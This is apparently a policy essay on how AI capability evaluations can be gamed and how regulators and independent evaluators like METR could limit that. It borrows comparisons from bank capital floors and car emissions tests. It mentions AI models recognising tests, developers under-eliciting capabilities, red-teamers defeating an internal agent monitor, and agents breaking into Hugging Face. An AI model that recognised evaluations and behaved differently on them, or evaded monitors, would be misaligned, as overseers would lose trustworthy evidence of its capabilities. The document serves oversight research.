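A bank cannot use its own model to cut its capital requirement more than 27.5% below the level set by the standard method. Once the model's result is below that floor, lowering it further, for example from €50 billion to €30 billion, gains the bank nothing. Regulators can enforce the limit without proving that the model is wrong. A similar rule could apply to AI test results.

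The output floor leaves banks some room to understate risk. A bank whose model gives €90 billion can still reduce its required capital by lowering its estimates to €72.5 billion. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so high modeled weights on mortgages or other lending can offset understated risk on company loans. Once a bank reaches the floor, the crude standardized weights determine its required capital, which gives it an incentive to choose riskier borrowers. The European Union set the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% in 2030, so it is too early to measure the effect.

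### How AI differs from cars and loans

AI developers gain from a low result on capability tests, as carmakers do on emissions tests and banks do when they estimate their risk. In crash tests, a carmaker has to build a stronger car to get a good rating, so even one that cares only about the rating protects some people. Emissions tests and bank risk estimates are therefore better comparisons for capability tests, and their records are worse than that of crash tests.

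AI tests can go out of date within months, whereas European regulators used the old driving cycle for about two decades after its last amendment, and the insurers' institute ran its first crash test for 17 years before adding a harder one. AI developers can also react faster than carmakers, because they can retrain a model in weeks, while strengthening the passenger's side of an SUV can mean waiting for the next redesign. The gap in car emissions took 15 years to grow from 8% to about 40%, but a similar gap in AI could open between two releases. However, a standards body can replace a software test faster than car regulators can agree on a new driving cycle, if it has new tasks ready.

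Driving varies a lot, but it is one activity, and the average over a million cars gives a reliable road value. The same language model writes letters, finds software flaws and explains laboratory protocols. A regulator can't judge how dangerous the model is from an average across those uses, because the danger comes from the few people who would try hardest to misuse it. The AI equivalent of a road test would have to imitate a determined attacker who changes methods after each failure. It also couldn't be run in real conditions, since testers can't let a model attack a working hospital or help make a real virus.

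Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize the emissions test. But an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, and no regulator could find the cause by reading a few lines of code.

Regulators supervise thousands of banks, while only about five companies develop the most advanced AI models. Close supervision is practical with so few companies, since a team with one inspector per developer could follow each company's tests all year. But the small number also rules out the statistical methods that exposed the banks. Behn and colleagues could compare many lenders and loans, and Plosser and Santos could compare several banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk. Developers don't rate each other's models, so the nearest substitute is to have several independent evaluators test the same model and check whether the developer's result is lower than theirs.

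In car testing and banking, people could check the tests against what happened later. Drivers logged their fuel use, researchers measured exhaust behind moving cars, borrowers defaulted, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014 alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety created its small-overlap test after studying deaths in cars that its previous test had rated good. AI has no comparable record for the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. Hacking is a partial exception, because attacks happen often and investigators can sometimes establish what a model contributed, as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For biological weapons, a regulator could not learn from experience that a test measured the wrong skill or set the pass mark too high.

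## What can limit the discretion that fixed methods leave?

A regulator can rarely check a capability test's results against later events, so it would have to limit the developer's choices in advance or have someone inspect them. Several remedies do one or the other, but each covers only some of the choices left after a standard has fixed the tasks, the effort and the scoring.

### Making the developer defend its reasoning

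The most damaging of those choices is deciding what a score means. Barnett and Thiergart address it by proposing that developers be required to state and justify the assumptions behind a safety claim. Suppose a model solves 30% of the required hacking tasks and its developer concludes that it could not break into a well-defended company. That conclusion holds only if every real break-in needs the skills the tasks measure. If the model could instead persuade an employee to reveal a password, its low score is weak evidence that it couldn't break in. Once the developer has written the assumption down, a reviewer knows to look for a route that doesn't need those skills.

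Barnett and Thiergart think some assumptions are easier to justify when the danger is a human attacker. Testers can give themselves advantages that the attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If they still fail, an attacker who has only the monitored public version will probably fail too. That comparison doesn't work when the danger is a model acting on its own, because testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might find a route that no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would not let a developer use the results to argue that a model is safe.

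Outside review has changed how one company justified its conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it objected that the argument considered only full automation and overlooked the danger of a large speed-up without full automation. METR wrote two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion both times, so the review improved the reasoning but did not affect any decision about the model.

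The main drawback of this remedy is the expert time it takes. Some justifications would also have to stay secret, since a list of the attack routes a developer has considered could help an attacker. It also isn't clear that reviewers would have enough information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measurements. A fixed hacking test would at least give the auditor one definite claim to check.

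### Reporting what the testers did

Some of the remaining choices do harm mainly because nobody outside the company can see them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would bring many of them into the open. Its authors consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Their checklist asks a developer to state, among other things:

- the exact version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on
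- how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the score is
- what result would have ruled the danger in or out
- what evidence would show its conclusion to be wrong
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement over what the results meant

The first item would expose a company that tested a weaker version or counted refusals as failures. A rule like the last one, extended to AI research, might have revealed the doubts that Anthropic left out of its public August report.

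Even sensible changes to a test can mislead readers who don't know about them. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones, which made the test harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know this and compared the new score with older ones would have underestimated the model.

Reporting takes little effort, and the standard comes with a three-page template. Where details could help someone build a weapon, the developer would give them to an independent body such as AISI, and the published report would include a statement from that body. But the standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item by thoroughly describing a weak test. The developer could also enter false information, although a specific false statement is easier to punish than a vague one, particularly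 under California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Suppose a model's true success rate on a hacking test is 52% and the pass mark is 50%. On a test of about 71 tasks, the size of AISI's main set of short hacking problems, the standard error is about six points, so the model would score below the mark about 37% of the time by chance. If the developer runs four equally defensible versions of the test, with different prompts or different selections of tasks, and the errors are independent, at least one score will fall below the mark about 84% of the time. The real figure would be lower for versions that share tasks, because their errors would be similar. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, the report would look the same as if it had run one version.

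Developers could not do this if they had to file their method and pass mark with an outsider before testing. *STREAM* asks developers to state whether they set in advance the conditions that would refute their conclusions. Filing such a plan takes a few days of work.

A fixed test plan can be too rigid because testers learn as they go. OpenAI's staff built a new set of browser flaws only after they saw Astra recall an old one, so a plan that forbade additions would have prevented a useful test. A better rule would let developers add tests freely but require them to report every test in the plan, including any they later decided was faulty.

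A developer would also have to file the plan before the first capability test of any version of the model, because one that has tested early versions already has a good idea of the final score and can set a convenient pass mark before the final test. Even with that rule, a developer could set the pass mark too high from the start.

### Retesting a sample

An outside auditor can catch under-elicitation without repeating the whole test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 60 of 200 tasks, when thorough testing would have gotten it to solve 40 more. The auditor picks ten of the 140 failed tasks at random and tries them with better prompts and the same number of attempts. If the auditor can get the model to solve every task that thorough testing would, there is about a 97% chance that the model will solve at least one of the ten.

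One success might be luck, so the auditor would then take a larger sample. Forty of the failed tasks would be enough to estimate the missing 20 points to within about eight points. Five attempts at each would cost about $2,000, based on the $10 or so that AISI paid for an attempt with a large token budget. Sampling also makes smaller fines effective, because it catches more evaders. In the game with two developers, an inspector who caught one evader in four needed a fine above 12 to deter evasion, while one who caught 97% would need a fine only a little above 3.

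The main expense of a retest is a skilled auditor. If the developer's score is too low and the auditor is no better at eliciting the model's abilities, the two scores will agree and both will be too low. A retest can therefore show that a developer's score is too low, but it can't show that the score is high enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

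Most outside evaluation today isn't a retest in this sense. METR (2026) assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release in September, with ten business days of access. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment is still useful as a second opinion.

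### A one-way rule for the developer's own result

When a test body and a developer get different scores for the same model, someone has to decide which one counts. The output floor in banking, which stops a bank's own model from cutting its capital requirement by more than a set fraction, suggests a rule:

official estimate = the larger of the developer's result and f × the common result

The common result is the score that the test body gets with the prescribed method, and f is a fraction that the regulator sets. If the developer's own result is higher than the common one, it becomes the official estimate. If it is lower, it can reduce the estimate only as far as f allows. With f at 0.9 and a capability threshold of 50%, the rule works like this:

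| Common result | Developer's own result | Official estimate | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 55% | 55% | Yes |
| 58% | 40% | 52.2% | Yes |
| 52% | 48% | 48% | No |
| 35% | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| 35% | 35% | 35% | No |

In the second row, the developer gains nothing by testing lightly, because the estimate can't fall below 52.2%. In the third, the common result is close enough to the threshold that the developer's figure decides whether the model is cleared. This can happen whenever the common result is between 50% and about 55.6% (50% divided by 0.9). With the banks' fraction of 72.5%, a developer could clear a model that scored as high as 68% on the common test, so the fraction for AI should be much closer to 1.

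The last two rows could describe the same model, one that the prescribed prompt suits badly. Its developer crosses the threshold only if it elicits the model well. The rule lets developers raise their own estimates but gives them no reason to, so it would work much better if a higher score from any independent evaluator also counted.

The regulator could also set f at 1, so that a developer's result could only raise the estimate. Some reduction might be allowed because a common test can overstate a model's ability if the model has memorized answers or cheated. But a developer that found such a problem could instead ask the test body to correct the common result, which would be slower but harder to abuse.

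The two results are comparable only if they come from the same tasks. If the tasks are secret, the developer would have to give the test body its prompts and scaffolding to run. Taking the larger of two noisy scores also pushes the estimate up. With f at 1 and independent errors of six points each, the overshoot would average more than three points, so some models just under the threshold would get safeguards they didn't need. The effect of the fraction depends on the unit of measurement. A 10% allowance is meaningful on a percentage scale but very small for a time horizon, which a larger token budget can multiply by seven.

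Barnett and Thiergart do not propose a rule like this for AI. The European Code calls for something related, a safety margin for under-elicitation, but lets the company choose the size of that margin. Even under the rule, a developer could accept a score of 60% and argue that the model is safe for some other reason.

### Evaluators inside the company

None of these remedies helps with a model that the developer never submits. To assess such a model, an evaluator has to see the models the company uses internally. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR assessed the risk from each company's own use of AI agents, whether or not the company was about to release anything.

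Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

Between August and October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment gives an idea of what evaluators with inside access can learn. Brinsa points out that METR learned when unreleased models became available to most employees. A company that delays a test or a release can hide these dates from outsiders. But METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

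Insiders can also test safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, and a required capability test would not have revealed any of them.

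This kind of access takes a lot of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Answering the same question once at each of five companies would occupy about three people for a year, and assessing hacking and biology would require other specialists. METR could probably pay for this, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but finding the people may be harder.

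An evaluator with access to several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its public systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic had no veto over the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could redact any non-public information in the report. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

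The redactions matter because the public numbers are ambiguous. METR's main estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Readers can't see much of the evidence that led METR's staff to settle on about 2, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, has challenged this secrecy by asking Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on December 4. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinizes AI. I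 think Byrne is right, because Anthropic is worried about rivals, and letting a few officials read the evidence in private would give the public a second opinion at little risk to the company.

Reports don't always need heavy redaction. METR's study of the four companies left out almost nothing important to its conclusions. A study of research speed involves the trade secrets a company most wants to keep, so reports on hacking or biology tests may need fewer commercial redactions, though they would need others for security.

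METR's staff also said in 2025, after their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access makes gaming harder, because the evaluators can look for things the company did not think to show them. But a company that can decline requests can still steer the evaluators.

### How much access is enough

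The European Code requires companies to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, without spelling out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that they believe match the Code's wording:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
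|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of the internals, such as the probabilities of each word | Substantial | State of the art | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the internals, and further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

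An evaluator's level of access determines which kinds of under-elicitation it can find. With black-box access, it can improve the prompts and raise the token budget. Only evaluators with third-level access can freely train the model further, as a well-funded thief with a stolen copy might. Time is a separate limit. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is barely enough to repair broken tasks.

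Real arrangements don't always fit one level. METR had extensive information but could not use the unreleased models in its study of Anthropic's research speed. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 combined black-box access with more than minimal information. A rule would therefore do better to set model access, information and time separately.

Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators with grey-box access might work out a model's size and design, and those who see several companies' systems could carry ideas from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think that measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison, can probably control these risks, but setting them up takes staff time that companies may not have.

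### Access that others can withdraw

The UK's AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depends on goodwill and can disappear. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. Later that month the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute got its access back after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted.

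AISI is testing models before release again, according to the government's answer of December 3 in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). It also plans to publish details of new international technical standards. Without a law, though, any company could refuse a retest that such standards might call for, and the company with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. The EU's AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks, but far less experience of testing models.

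### Who pays the testers

California and other governments increasingly rely on evaluators, who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Hassabis's standards body would also get most of its money from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such funding to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. A rating agency that was too strict could lose customers, and an evaluator that depends on AI companies for its income would have the same problem.

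FINRA, Hassabis's model, deals with this partly by requiring more public than industry members on its board. The three specialists note that public members can develop conflicts of interest too, and propose splitting the work among three organizations with separate budgets. The first would take no money from AI companies and would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The second would build shared testing tools, which the companies could pay for. The third would run the evaluations.

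This would do most to protect the pass mark, because a company's money could not influence the people who set it. It would also make it harder for a test body to quietly soften a rule its customers found inconvenient. It would require public or charitable money, and coordination between the people who write tests and the people who run them. AISI's experience with elicitation shows that those who run tests often learn first which rules don't work.

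METR comes close to the independence the three specialists want. According to METR, it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies, and it depends on them even more for access to unreleased models, which no donor can buy for it. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. That definition is hard for anyone to meet fully while the company decides who gets access to its models.

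Government funding would not remove that weakness. A government interrupted AISI's access in September, and an American test body that relied on federal money could come under similar pressure to rush a favored company's model through testing or delay a rival's.
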